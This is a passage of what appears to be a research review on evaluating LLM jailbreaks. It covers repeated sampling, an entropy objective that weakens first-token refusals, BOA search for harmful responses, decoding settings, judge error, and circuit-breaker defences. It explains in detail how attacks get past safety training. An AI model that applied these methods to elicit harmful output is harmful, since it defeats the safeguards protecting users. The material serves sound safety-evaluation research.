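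| | Possible answers | Score of greedy answer | Mean score | Expected highest score in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt K | Vague answer scoring 0.3 (55%), refusal (45%) | **0.30** | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Prompt L | Refusal (60%), partial answer scoring 0.6 (40%) | 0 | **0.24** | 0.60 |
| Prompt M | Refusal (98%), full answer scoring 1 (2%) | 0 | 0.02 | **0.64** |

An objective that finds prompts like M would look useless in a greedy evaluation, so the success measure should match the feature the objective is meant to optimize.

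### The repeated-sampling formula

If each sampled answer is harmful with probability p and the samples are independent, then

P(at least one harmful answer in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For prompt M, p is 0.02. The chance that all 50 sampled answers are harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 64%, even though the greedy answer is a refusal.

The formula applies to one prompt, but an attack success rate (ASR) is an average over many requests. If 100 requests all have a p of 0.02, the expected ASR is 2% with one sample and 64% with 50. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the ASR is 2% with either number of samples. A single-sample result can't distinguish a model with the first pattern from one with the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p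 as unknown and models how it varies between requests with a beta distribution.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed such a difference on 100 harmful requests. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed the average success of one attempt, except at the highest settings, but it made the probability of success vary much more from request to request.

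The samples also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by n. A value near 1 means nearly every attempt produced a new response, while 50 greedy answers to one fixed prompt would give 0.02.

Some attackers need an attack that works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ. With a p of 0.9 and ten attempts, at least one success is virtually certain, but the probability that all ten succeed is only 35%.

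### From one answer to a distribution

Researchers attacked models by changing only the decoding settings before they combined this method with optimized prompts. Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) that such changes could elicit harmful answers. They suggested that safety training may overfit to the default settings.

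Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, replaced the single greedy answer with a statistical bound on p. They sample n answers, count the harmful ones, and compute an upper limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence. If none of the answers is harmful, the 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

One harmless sample therefore only shows that p is below 95%. Fifty harmless samples lower that limit to 5.8%, and 1,024 lower it to 0.29%. A prompt with p at 0.29% would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in another 1,024 attempts.

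Scholten and colleagues first used their method to test unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. One model, trained to forget Harry Potter, appeared to have forgotten it under greedy decoding. Sampling showed that the model could still produce some of the correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using the requests as written, without an attack. Three models that generally looked robust under greedy decoding did not look robust under sampling.

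Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the idea from one prompt to everything users might send. If query i produces the harmful behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 queries has a probability of 0.0005, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%, although no single query works reliably. A developer can't run billions of queries before release, so Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst ones will be. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 0.001 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, a factor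 of two thirds. Multiplying by the same factor gives 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%.

Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but, like any fixed target, misses other wordings. In a smaller test that used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

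The queries in these experiments were not adapted to the attacked model. Jones and colleagues note that the alternative, optimization, can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

### Splitting compute between optimizing and sampling

None of this work sampled many answers to an optimized prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues studied how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of compute between improving a prompt and sampling answers to it in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They describe an attack by its number of steps and a list of how many answers it draws at each step. For GCG, every entry in the list is zero except the last, which is one.

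They measure compute in arithmetic operations. One pass through a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 256-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 7.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings, takes 2 × 7.5 billion × 256, or about 3.8 trillion operations. A GCG step takes roughly 90 times as many, and a REINFORCE-GCG step nearly 400 times as many. The standard attack generates only one answer after optimization, although the 250 GCG steps in their experiments use about as much compute as generating 23,000 answers.

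Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR, BEAST and Liu's AutoDAN on the first 100 HarmBench requests. They attacked four models:

- Gemma 3 1B
- Llama 3.1 8B
- Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content
- a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to go back to refusing after a partly compliant opening

They left the searches unchanged but saved every intermediate prompt, then sampled answers to each one at a temperature of 0.7. They counted an answer as harmful if the StrongREJECT evaluator scored it above 0.5. Because they stored all the answers, they could calculate, without rerunning the attacks, what different sampling schedules would have achieved.

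They compared three schedules for sampling answers. The first draws all the answers from the final prompt. The second spreads them over the whole run, so with 50 samples and 250 steps, every fifth prompt gets one answer. The third concentrates them on the last few prompts, for example ten answers to each of the last five. All three did much better than a single greedy answer and differed little from each other.

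At equal compute, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It matched the standard attack's results with up to 100 times less compute, and the attacks that did so with the least compute usually combined fewer optimization steps with 100 to 200 samples. Both figures are the largest improvements among all combinations of attack and model, and the compute count excludes the judge that has to pick out the harmful answer. Fewer operations also don't make an attack proportionally faster, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently unless the attacker generates many answers in parallel.

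In the following table, each pair gives the success rate with one sample and with 50.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 61% / 96% | 71% / 96% | 1% / 8% | 1% / 4% |
| BEAST | 9% / 27% | 21% / 52% | 1% / 3% | 0% / 4% |
| PAIR | 18% / 44% | 12% / 36% | 1% / 5% | 2% / 12% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% / 84% | 37% / 68% | 4% / 13% | 12% / 54% |
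| GCG | 25% / 73% | 32% / 65% | 3% / 12% | 6% / 37% |

The gains come from drawing many samples rather than from sampling itself. Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers were harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. This qualifies Scholten and colleagues' claim that average harm is higher under sampling, which they illustrated with one request per model.

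Sampling also changed how the models compare. Beyer and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 looks more robust to GCG than Llama 3.1 with one sample (25% attack success against 32%) but less robust with 50 (73% against 65%). With 100 requests, chance could explain either gap. The change is clearer for REINFORCE-GCG, where the two models tie at 37% with one sample but are 16 points apart with 50. The defended models differ even more. Their defences look equally good with one sample, when GCG succeeds on 3% and 6% of requests, but with 50 samples it succeeds on 12% and 37%.

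The circuit-breaker results also show that the risk varies widely between requests. If every request had a 3% chance of success per sample, the attack would succeed on 78% of them within 50 samples. The actual figure was 12%, so the attack must have had almost no chance on most requests. Some of the 12% may also be judge errors, since one false positive in 50 answers is enough to count as a success.

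### What the optimizers changed

Beyer and colleagues also used the 50 answers to every intermediate prompt to check whether the prompts got better during an attack. They compared the success rate over the 50 answers at each step with the rate at the first step. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced consistently better prompts. AutoDAN improved clearly only on the circuit-breaker model, and BEAST only on Llama 3.1. AutoDAN's hand-written starting templates already worked so well on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 that they left little room for improvement.

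An attack that samples an answer at every step and reports any success can appear to be improving its prompts when it succeeds mostly through repeated sampling. A falling loss doesn't rule this out. AutoDAN and BEAST both minimize the target-likelihood loss, but on most models their prompts got no better.

On most models, the answers formed two or three clusters by score. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers scored roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored higher. GCG made refusals less likely but, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2, hardly changed the ratio of harmful answers to incomplete or irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they lengthened GCG's suffixes.

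REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful answers directly, produced nearly the same curves, so the affirmative target's known failure to distinguish harmful from harmless compliance does not seem to explain this pattern. Beyer and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between judges, since the attack used HarmBench's classifier and the evaluation used StrongREJECT. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT guiding it and got similar results, which they cannot explain. This counts against the simplest account of why scoring answers helps, which is that it steers the search toward harmful rather than harmless compliance. Scoring may instead make the search better at finding ways around a refusal.

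### The entropy objective

An attacker who samples many answers doesn't need any particular answer to be likely, as long as the model stops giving the same refusal every time. Beyer and colleagues turned this into an objective that has no target string and needs no judge. It maximizes the entropy of the answer's first token:

The objective is L(s) = − H, where H = − Σ p(x | q, s) log p(x | q, s) and the sum runs over every x in an allowed set of tokens.

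The allowed set excludes control tokens such as the one that ends the answer, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a model begins with "I" (the start of "I can't help") with probability 0.97 and with "Sure", "Here" or "To" with probability 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17. If a suffix makes all four equally likely, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the probability of "I" falls to 0.25. The objective doesn't specify which of the other openings should become more likely, so probability can shift to whichever ones fit the model best.

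The entropy objective is also a proxy, and a loose one. A model that divides its probability evenly between "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" has high entropy but refuses every time. The objective works only if it raises the probability of some openings that lead to compliance.

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with each objective, and in each pair below the affirmative target comes first and entropy second.

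| Model | 5 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 1 sample | 250 steps, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% / 56% | 20% / 6% | 87% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% / 64% | 37% / 29% | 79% / 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7% / 3% | 2% / 1% | 11% / 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% / 5% | 4% / 1% | 52% / 55% |

The affirmative figures differ from those in the comparison of the five attacks, probably because that one adjusted for compute.

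With one sample, the affirmative target succeeds more often than the entropy objective on every model, and more than three times as often on Gemma 3. With 50 samples, their success rates are within eight points of each other on every model, a difference that 100 requests are too few to detect reliably. An evaluator who used only the single-sample measure would have rejected entropy as clearly worse.

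Entropy's advantage comes early in the search. After five steps on Llama 3.1, it reached 64%, compared with 46% for the affirmative target. Fifty samples of the unmodified request also reached 46%, so five steps of optimizing towards "Sure, here is" apparently added nothing to sampling alone. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching to the affirmative target later, but they didn't test this combination.

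The entropy attack's harmful answers also began more like the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests. In one case, the request concerned a romance scam, but HarmBench's target mistakenly named a technical-support scam. The affirmative attack produced the wrong kind of script, while the entropy attack, which did not use the target, kept to the original request.

Beyer and colleagues conjecture that the deeply aligned Llama 2 had learned to recover only from the kind of affirmative answer in its training data, and that the entropy objective leads it to a wider range of openings. However, the affirmative target did almost equally well on this model with 50 samples, so the results don't support the conjecture over the simpler explanation that sampling exposes weaknesses under either objective.

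Raising the temperature also makes the first token less predictable, but it does the same to every later token. On unmodified requests to Llama 3.1, the success rate with 1,000 samples per request peaked at a temperature of about 1 and fell sharply above that as the text became incoherent. At the two temperatures listed in detail, 1,000 samples succeeded on 61% to 71% of requests, while 50 samples after an entropy attack succeeded on 84%.

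### Searching the answers instead of the prompts

Random sampling rarely reaches an unlikely answer. BOA, from *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025), searches for such answers directly. It keeps the prompt fixed and treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. Given a model, a prompt, a decoding method and a judge, it tries to determine whether the tree contains a harmful response with probability above a threshold. The paper calls this the jailbreak oracle problem.

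Longer responses are less probable, so the threshold varies with length. By default, it is one ten-thousandth of the expected probability of a response of that length, estimated on harmless prompts. The threshold applies to one exact sequence of tokens, although Lin and colleagues describe it as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. If a typical 100-token response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a harmful response at the threshold has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. The prompt's p, which is the total probability of all its harmful responses, could be far higher, but the search doesn't measure it.

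BOA starts by sampling ten ordinary answers. If none is harmful, it searches the tree. It generates short trial continuations from each partial response, scores them with a judge and extends the most promising branches first. Within the first 20 tokens, BOA ignores the model's probabilities when generating these continuations, because refusals usually dominate there. The search ends when BOA finds a harmful response, has explored every branch above the threshold or has run for ten minutes.

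Without any attack, BOA found harmful responses to more of the 128 harmful requests than random sampling did with the same number of tokens. The share rose from 11.7% to 24.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.1% to 21.1% on Qwen 3 8B. On Gemma 3 4B it rose only from 32.0% to 34.4%, so sampling had already found nearly everything that BOA could on that model. These rates are lower limits because many searches didn't finish. On Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% ran out of time without finding a harmful response, and only about 6% established that the tree contained none above the threshold.

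Lin and colleagues also ran BOA on prompts from existing attacks. On Llama 3.1, GCG with AdvPrefix targets succeeded on 25.0% of requests under greedy decoding, and BOA found harmful responses to 39.1% of the same prompts. On Qwen 3, the rate for TAP, an attack in which a language model writes and prunes prompts, rose from 13.3% under greedy decoding to 46.9% with BOA. BOA also found harmful responses to 24.2% of the plain requests on Llama 3.1, so optimizing the prompt with GCG raised BOA's rate by about 15 points.

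### Top-k and top-p decoding

Most deployed models sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k decoding keeps the k most probable tokens at each position. Top-p decoding keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (a different p from the one in the sampling formula). If a model assigns probability 0.95 to "I" as the first token and 0.002 to "Here", a top-p setting of 0.9 keeps only "I", so the response cannot begin with "Here". A top-k setting of 5 keeps "Here" if it is among the five most likely tokens.

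On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful responses to 24.2% of requests under the default top-p setting and to more than 90% under every top-k setting Lin and colleagues tried. The difference comes partly from how the settings are defined, because top-k always leaves more branches open when the model is confident. BOA's result depends on whether a path to a harmful response exists, not on how often the model takes it, so users wouldn't necessarily see harmful answers to 90% of requests. "Here" would still come up only about once in 500 answers.

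Lin and colleagues report that 30 of the 128 requests resisted BOA under the default setting but not under any of the alternatives. They take this to support the earlier suggestion that safety training overfits to default decoding. But the default search exhausted the tree for only about eight requests, so it had presumably run out of time on at least 22 of the 30. BOA might have succeeded on some of those under the default setting too if the search had continued.

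### Success rates and attempt budgets

Sampling more answers can only raise a best-of-n success rate, so a higher rate at n = 50 is not by itself evidence of a better attack or a weaker model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one answer each, but with 100 answers each, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by a stricter judge.

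Attempt limits can also change which attack scores higher. In the same study, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 32 points higher on Vicuna than a fixed science-fiction template, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the template only one. When each was allowed up to five, the template scored 50 points higher. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

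Published attacks differ even more. Beyer and colleagues compiled typical settings and found that GCG is evaluated on one answer per request, PAIR on up to 90, and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues on up to 10,000. The last figure matters when interpreting the 100% success rates reported for random search. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size can fix this, because the two numbers measure different things.

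A fixed compute budget answers much of the objection, because every sample then leaves less compute for optimization. The 37-point gain remains under such a budget. Reporting n, and ideally the success rate at several values of n, answers the rest and also shows which models resist repeated attempts. For example, BOA found nothing on a model defended with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, and switching to top-k decoding raised the rate only to 2.3%.

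However, some attackers are limited more by queries than by compute. Someone attacking a model through a company's interface may pay for each query and risk being blocked, while the GCG steps run on an open model and use no queries. For that attacker, 50 samples could cost more than the GCG steps, and a prompt that works on the first attempt is worth much more than it would be if only compute mattered.

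## Human checks of the judges behind the success rates

A judge's mistakes distort an attack's reported success rate. They can also change which prompts the attack finds if it optimizes the judge's score rather than a fixed target. Several groups have compared judges' verdicts with people's, and the results range from close agreement to little better than chance.

### Harmless answers that look compliant

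Zhu and colleagues used their 800 hand-labelled GCG answers, 200 from each of four models, to test three common judges. The first two were HarmBench's classifier, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, and JailbreakBench's judge, which is Llama 3 70B with written instructions. The third was StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues released in 2024 and which gives a score from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues ran the version fine-tuned from Gemma 2B. They also built their own judge by giving Llama 3.1 70B instructions that stress whether an answer is complete and faithful to the request. That judge reasons before deciding, and they prefill its reply with an agreeable opening so that it doesn't refuse to assess sensitive answers.

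| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

The figures show how often each judge agreed with the human labels, and they look better than they are because roughly 90% of the attempts on each model failed. A judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with people about 90% of the time. On Gemma 2, all four judges agreed less often than that.

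StrongREJECT had a small advantage because Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off for a harmful score, 0.6, to suit these same answers. Their own judge may have had one too, since they wrote both its instructions and the labels.

Zhu and colleagues report that the three existing judges overstated success by up to 30 points, and that a true rate of 10% on Gemma 2 was measured as nearly 40%. The agreement rates imply a slightly smaller error, because a judge that disagrees with people on 24% of answers can overstate the success rate by at most 24 points. Even so, most of the successes the worst judges reported on Gemma 2 were false.

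The judges' false positives were incomplete or unfaithful answers, not direct refusals. In one example, the model restated the request after "Sure, here is" and stopped. HarmBench's and JailbreakBench's judges labeled this harmful, while StrongREJECT scored it 0.13. In another, the model took the word "plant" literally and gave gardening advice. All three judges labeled that answer harmful, with StrongREJECT scoring it 0.93. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges on the answers of older models, which mostly either refused or complied in full.

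### Which objective the errors favour

Such errors can reverse the ranking of two objectives. Suppose a judge flags every harmful answer, 30% of harmless answers that sound compliant, and no refusals. Two hypothetical attacks would then get these results.

| | Harmful | Harmless but compliant | Refusal | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 10% | 85% | 5% | 35.5% |
| Second attack | 25% | 5% | 70% | 26.5% |

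The first attack looks better, although it produces fewer than half as many harmful answers. The affirmative target gave a similar result on Gemma 2, where GCG eliminated most refusals without getting many harmful answers. Phrase matching is even more biased in this way, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

Zhu and colleagues' rescored results show how much this matters in practice. Each pair below gives the success rates under one judge when GCG wrote the whole prompt, first with the old target and then with the target chosen by AdvPrefix.

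| Judge | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% / 82.2% | 21.5% / 66.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 38.0% / 82.2% | 20.1% / 70.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 14.5% / 84.2% | 9.4% / 64.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 14.1% / 79.5% | 7.4% / 51.2% |

On Llama 3, the old, affirmative target's success rate was 24 points higher under JailbreakBench's judge than under Zhu and colleagues' judge, while the chosen target's was only 3 points higher. This reduced the chosen target's measured gain from 65 points to 44. On Gemma 2, HarmBench's classifier scored both targets 14 or 15 points higher, which left the gain almost unchanged. There is therefore a bias towards the affirmative target on Llama 3, but it depends on the model and the judge. Judge error can't explain the chosen target's advantage, which was at least 44 points in every case.

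### Why human checks disagree

Wu and colleagues' check of their ECHO attack was much more favourable to HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with each of two annotators nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The annotators labelled ECHO's top answer to each of 100 requests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, without seeing any automated score. Of the 200 answers, the classifier judged 71.0% successful and the annotators 70.5% and 72.5%. The classifier agreed with one annotator on 94.5% of answers and with the other on 91.5%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 95.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.87, 0.79 and 0.88 for the three pairs, respectively.

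This supports ECHO's single-answer results on those two models. The annotators didn't label its best-of-25 results or its answers from Gemma 3, where the automated judges diverge most. On Gemma 3, the success rate for misinformation requests with the best of 25 prompts was 97.1% by HarmBench's classifier, but the mean StrongREJECT score was only 0.53. On GPT-5.4, the success rate by the classifier was only 10%, but the mean StrongREJECT score was similar, at 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to answers that lack detail, which StrongREJECT penalizes but the classifier doesn't. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, where StrongREJECT scored more leniently, and only human labels could show which judge was more accurate.

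*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger study, reports the opposite result. On average, the four judges it tested did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers attacked four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with five methods, including GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, on 100 HarmBench requests. They collected 6,642 human labels, 2,370 of their own and 4,272 from paid labellers who had passed a quiz. A manual review of 90 paid assignments found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful. The researchers tested the judges, which included HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful.

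Much of the difference comes from which answers the researchers labelled. They labelled only those that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, to avoid spending their budget on thousands of obvious refusals, and this removed most of the easy cases. If a judge gets 900 clear answers right and guesses on 100 difficult ones, it agrees with people 95% of the time overall but 50% of the time on the difficult ones. The lower figure matters more when an attack's reported successes come mostly from the difficult group.

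Of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% were true successes. The paper swaps the two percentages and reports 78% as harmful. At most 60% could have been harmful, because the paper counts levels 3 to 5 of its harm scale as harmful and reports fewer answers at each successive level from 1 to 5. The 22% figure applies only to this collection, which includes attacks that sample heavily and so give the judge many chances to be wrong.

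The two teams' human labels also measure different things. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it was realistic. If a judge labeled detailed but useless instructions as harmful, that could be correct in the first study and a false positive in the second.

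Judges can miss harmful answers too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing features such as an answer's style raised a judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. When answers were deliberately manipulated, some judges classified every harmful one as safe. An objective that elicits harmful answers in an unusual form can therefore look weaker than it is, as happened when IRIS made models answer in code or another language. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers, because nobody labelled the answers it had judged safe.

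### Optimizing the judge's mistakes

Even when a judge is accurate, most of the prompts a search selects with it can be false positives. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate prompts produce harmful answers, and the judge flags all 10 but also flags 2% of the other 990. It classifies about 98% of the prompts correctly, but about 20 of the 30 it flags are harmless, so a search that returns any flagged prompt fails about two times out of three. If the same judge evaluates the result, the measured success rate is 100%.

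REINFORCE-GCG's main results have this weakness because HarmBench's classifier both supplied the scores used in optimization and judged the final answers. The affirmative target it was compared with was optimized without the classifier. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's shortcomings affect their objective, and that StrongREJECT agrees slightly better with people than HarmBench's classifier does. They say they saw no systematic problems in a random selection of successful attacks, which they published, and that the objective should improve as judges do.

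Some of the published examples counted as successes look doubtful. In one, the request is about downloading pirated files, and the answer advises the reader to choose legal content. In another, the request is for a graphic description of cruelty to an animal, and the answer is an allegory about a butterfly. Three of the seven suffixes shown for Gemma 1.1 7B contain the word "sarcasm" or "sarcastic", and all three judges misclassified a sarcastic answer in Zhu and colleagues' example. However, Geisler and colleagues printed only the first few lines of each answer, so the rest may be more harmful, and many of the other examples clearly comply with the request.

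Their appendix has stronger evidence for PGD. To save memory, they guided PGD with a smaller HarmBench judge based on Mistral 7B, then evaluated it with the usual judge based on Llama 2 13B. In each pair, the affirmative target comes first and scored answers second.

| Model | Guiding judge, 128 tokens | Separate judge, 128 tokens | Separate judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66% / 96% | 58% / 70% | 56% / 82% |
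| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52% / 93% | 54% / 77% | 54% / 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 26% | 19% / 24% | 17% / 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 60% | 55% / 48% | 57% / 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84% / 97% | 80% / 90% | 87% / 94% |

For answers of 128 tokens, switching to the separate judge lowered the success rate by an average of 3 points for the affirmative target and 13 points for scored answers. The larger drop would be expected if the search had exploited mistakes made by the judge that guided it. The average gain from scoring answers fell from 18 points to 9, and on Llama 3 it became a loss of 7 points.

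With 512 tokens, the average gain recovers to 16 points, and scored answers lead on every model. Some answers may have become harmful only after the first 128 tokens, but a longer text also gives a judge more to misread, and the figures don't separate these explanations. Both judges come from HarmBench, so they may share errors that neither comparison can reveal.

For GCG, the appendix varies only the answer length and keeps the same judge. The sampling study by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues provides an outside check: it used HarmBench's classifier to guide REINFORCE-GCG but StrongREJECT to evaluate it. With one sample per request, REINFORCE-GCG beat ordinary GCG on all four models, but by only 1 to 12 points, compared with 9 to 38 points in the original experiment. The models and number of steps also differed, so shared judge error is only one possible reason for the smaller advantage.

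ECHO avoids the most direct form of this problem, because HarmSig guides its search but doesn't evaluate the result. When Wu and colleagues tested HarmSig on 4,460 held-out answers with a cut-off of 0.5, about 17% of the answers it flagged had not been rated harmful by the larger judges it imitates. A search over as many as 1,000 answers would have many chances to find such answers, but the blinded check suggests HarmBench's classifier didn't count many of them as successes.

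### False successes from repeated sampling

An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes even if it doesn't optimize the judge's score. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless answer independently with probability f, the repeated-sampling formula also gives the chance of at least one false success in n harmless answers, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 50 answers per request, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have been broken on about 39 of 100 requests.

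| False-positive rate | 1 answer | 50 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any false success below 5%, a judge would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1,000 for 50 answers and one in 195,000 for 10,000 answers. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to the characters of a request, can submit up to 10,000 versions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that this attack benefits disproportionately from false positives, even though it never optimizes a prompt against a judge.

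The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it gives the worst case for a given average error rate. If all the false positives came from two requests in 100, each with a 50% error rate, the average would still be 1%, but drawing 50 answers per request would produce only two false successes. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, since propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence. Clustering limits how much false positives inflate the overall success rate, but it also makes asking the same judge again about the same request an unreliable way to correct a mistake.

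### Reducing the effect of judge errors

The easiest safeguard is to evaluate with a different judge from the one that guided the attack. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a second judge with independent errors and the same 2% false-positive rate would keep the 10 real successes and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 false ones. A second judge that makes the same mistakes would remove none of the false successes, so judges built from different models and training data are preferable to two judges from one benchmark.

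People can then check a random sample of the answers the judge flagged as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If an attack reports 60% success and 70 of 100 sampled successes are real, the corrected rate is 42%, with a standard error of nearly three points from the sample check alone. Each objective needs its own check, because the judge's precision can differ between objectives. If an attack with another objective reports 50% success and 90% of its successes are real, its corrected rate is 45%, so it ranks above the first attack after correction.

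This correction removes false positives but doesn't restore harmful answers that the judge missed, so the audit should also include some answers that the judge labelled safe. When an attack draws many samples, the auditor has to check requests as well as individual answers, because the attack succeeds on a request if even one of several flagged answers is truly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request for this reason. It also provides a set of requests that are easier to judge consistently, but a test limited to them doesn't measure the model's behaviour on the difficult ones.

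Graded scores keep information that a yes-or-no label discards, such as the difference between a vague answer and a detailed one. Zhu and colleagues also had a judge compare each answer with one from an uncensored model. The attacked model's answers won about 10% of these comparisons when GCG used the old target and 30% to 50% when it used the chosen targets, so the chosen targets also made the answers more harmful relative to the uncensored model's. A graded judge can still be confidently wrong, as StrongREJECT was about the gardening advice, so people still need to read some of the answers.

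## Re-tests of defended models under a different objective

Researchers usually test a defence by running existing attacks on a model with and without it. If those attacks maximize the likelihood that the model begins its response with "Sure, here is", a low success rate may mean that the defence has made harmful answers hard to get with any prompt, or only that it has stopped the model from following that opening with a harmful answer. Re-testing with a different objective helps to distinguish between these explanations.

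### What circuit breakers train

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to disrupt the internal states that produce a harmful answer, so that a model can't finish the answer even if it fails to refuse. They argue that these states don't depend on which attack led to them, so the defence should also work against attacks that don't exist yet.

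The training uses two sets of text. The first consists of harmful answers, with the requests removed for models that already refuse well, because the model would otherwise refuse and never enter the states in question. The second, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake and, for Llama 3, extra examples of proper refusals. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference, and training adjusts a small set of added weights to lower

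L = c₁ max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) + c₂ ‖h₀(z) − h(z)‖,

where x is harmful text, z is text from the retain set, h₀ gives the original model's activations and h gives the new model's.

The first term is a cosine similarity, which reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. If the activations were only two numbers, moving them from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would bring this term to zero, and turning them further would not reduce the loss. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. At the start of training, c₁ is at its full value and c₂ is zero, and by the end the two are equal.

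On Llama 3 8B, HarmBench's classifier and a manual check gave these success rates.

| Attack | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |

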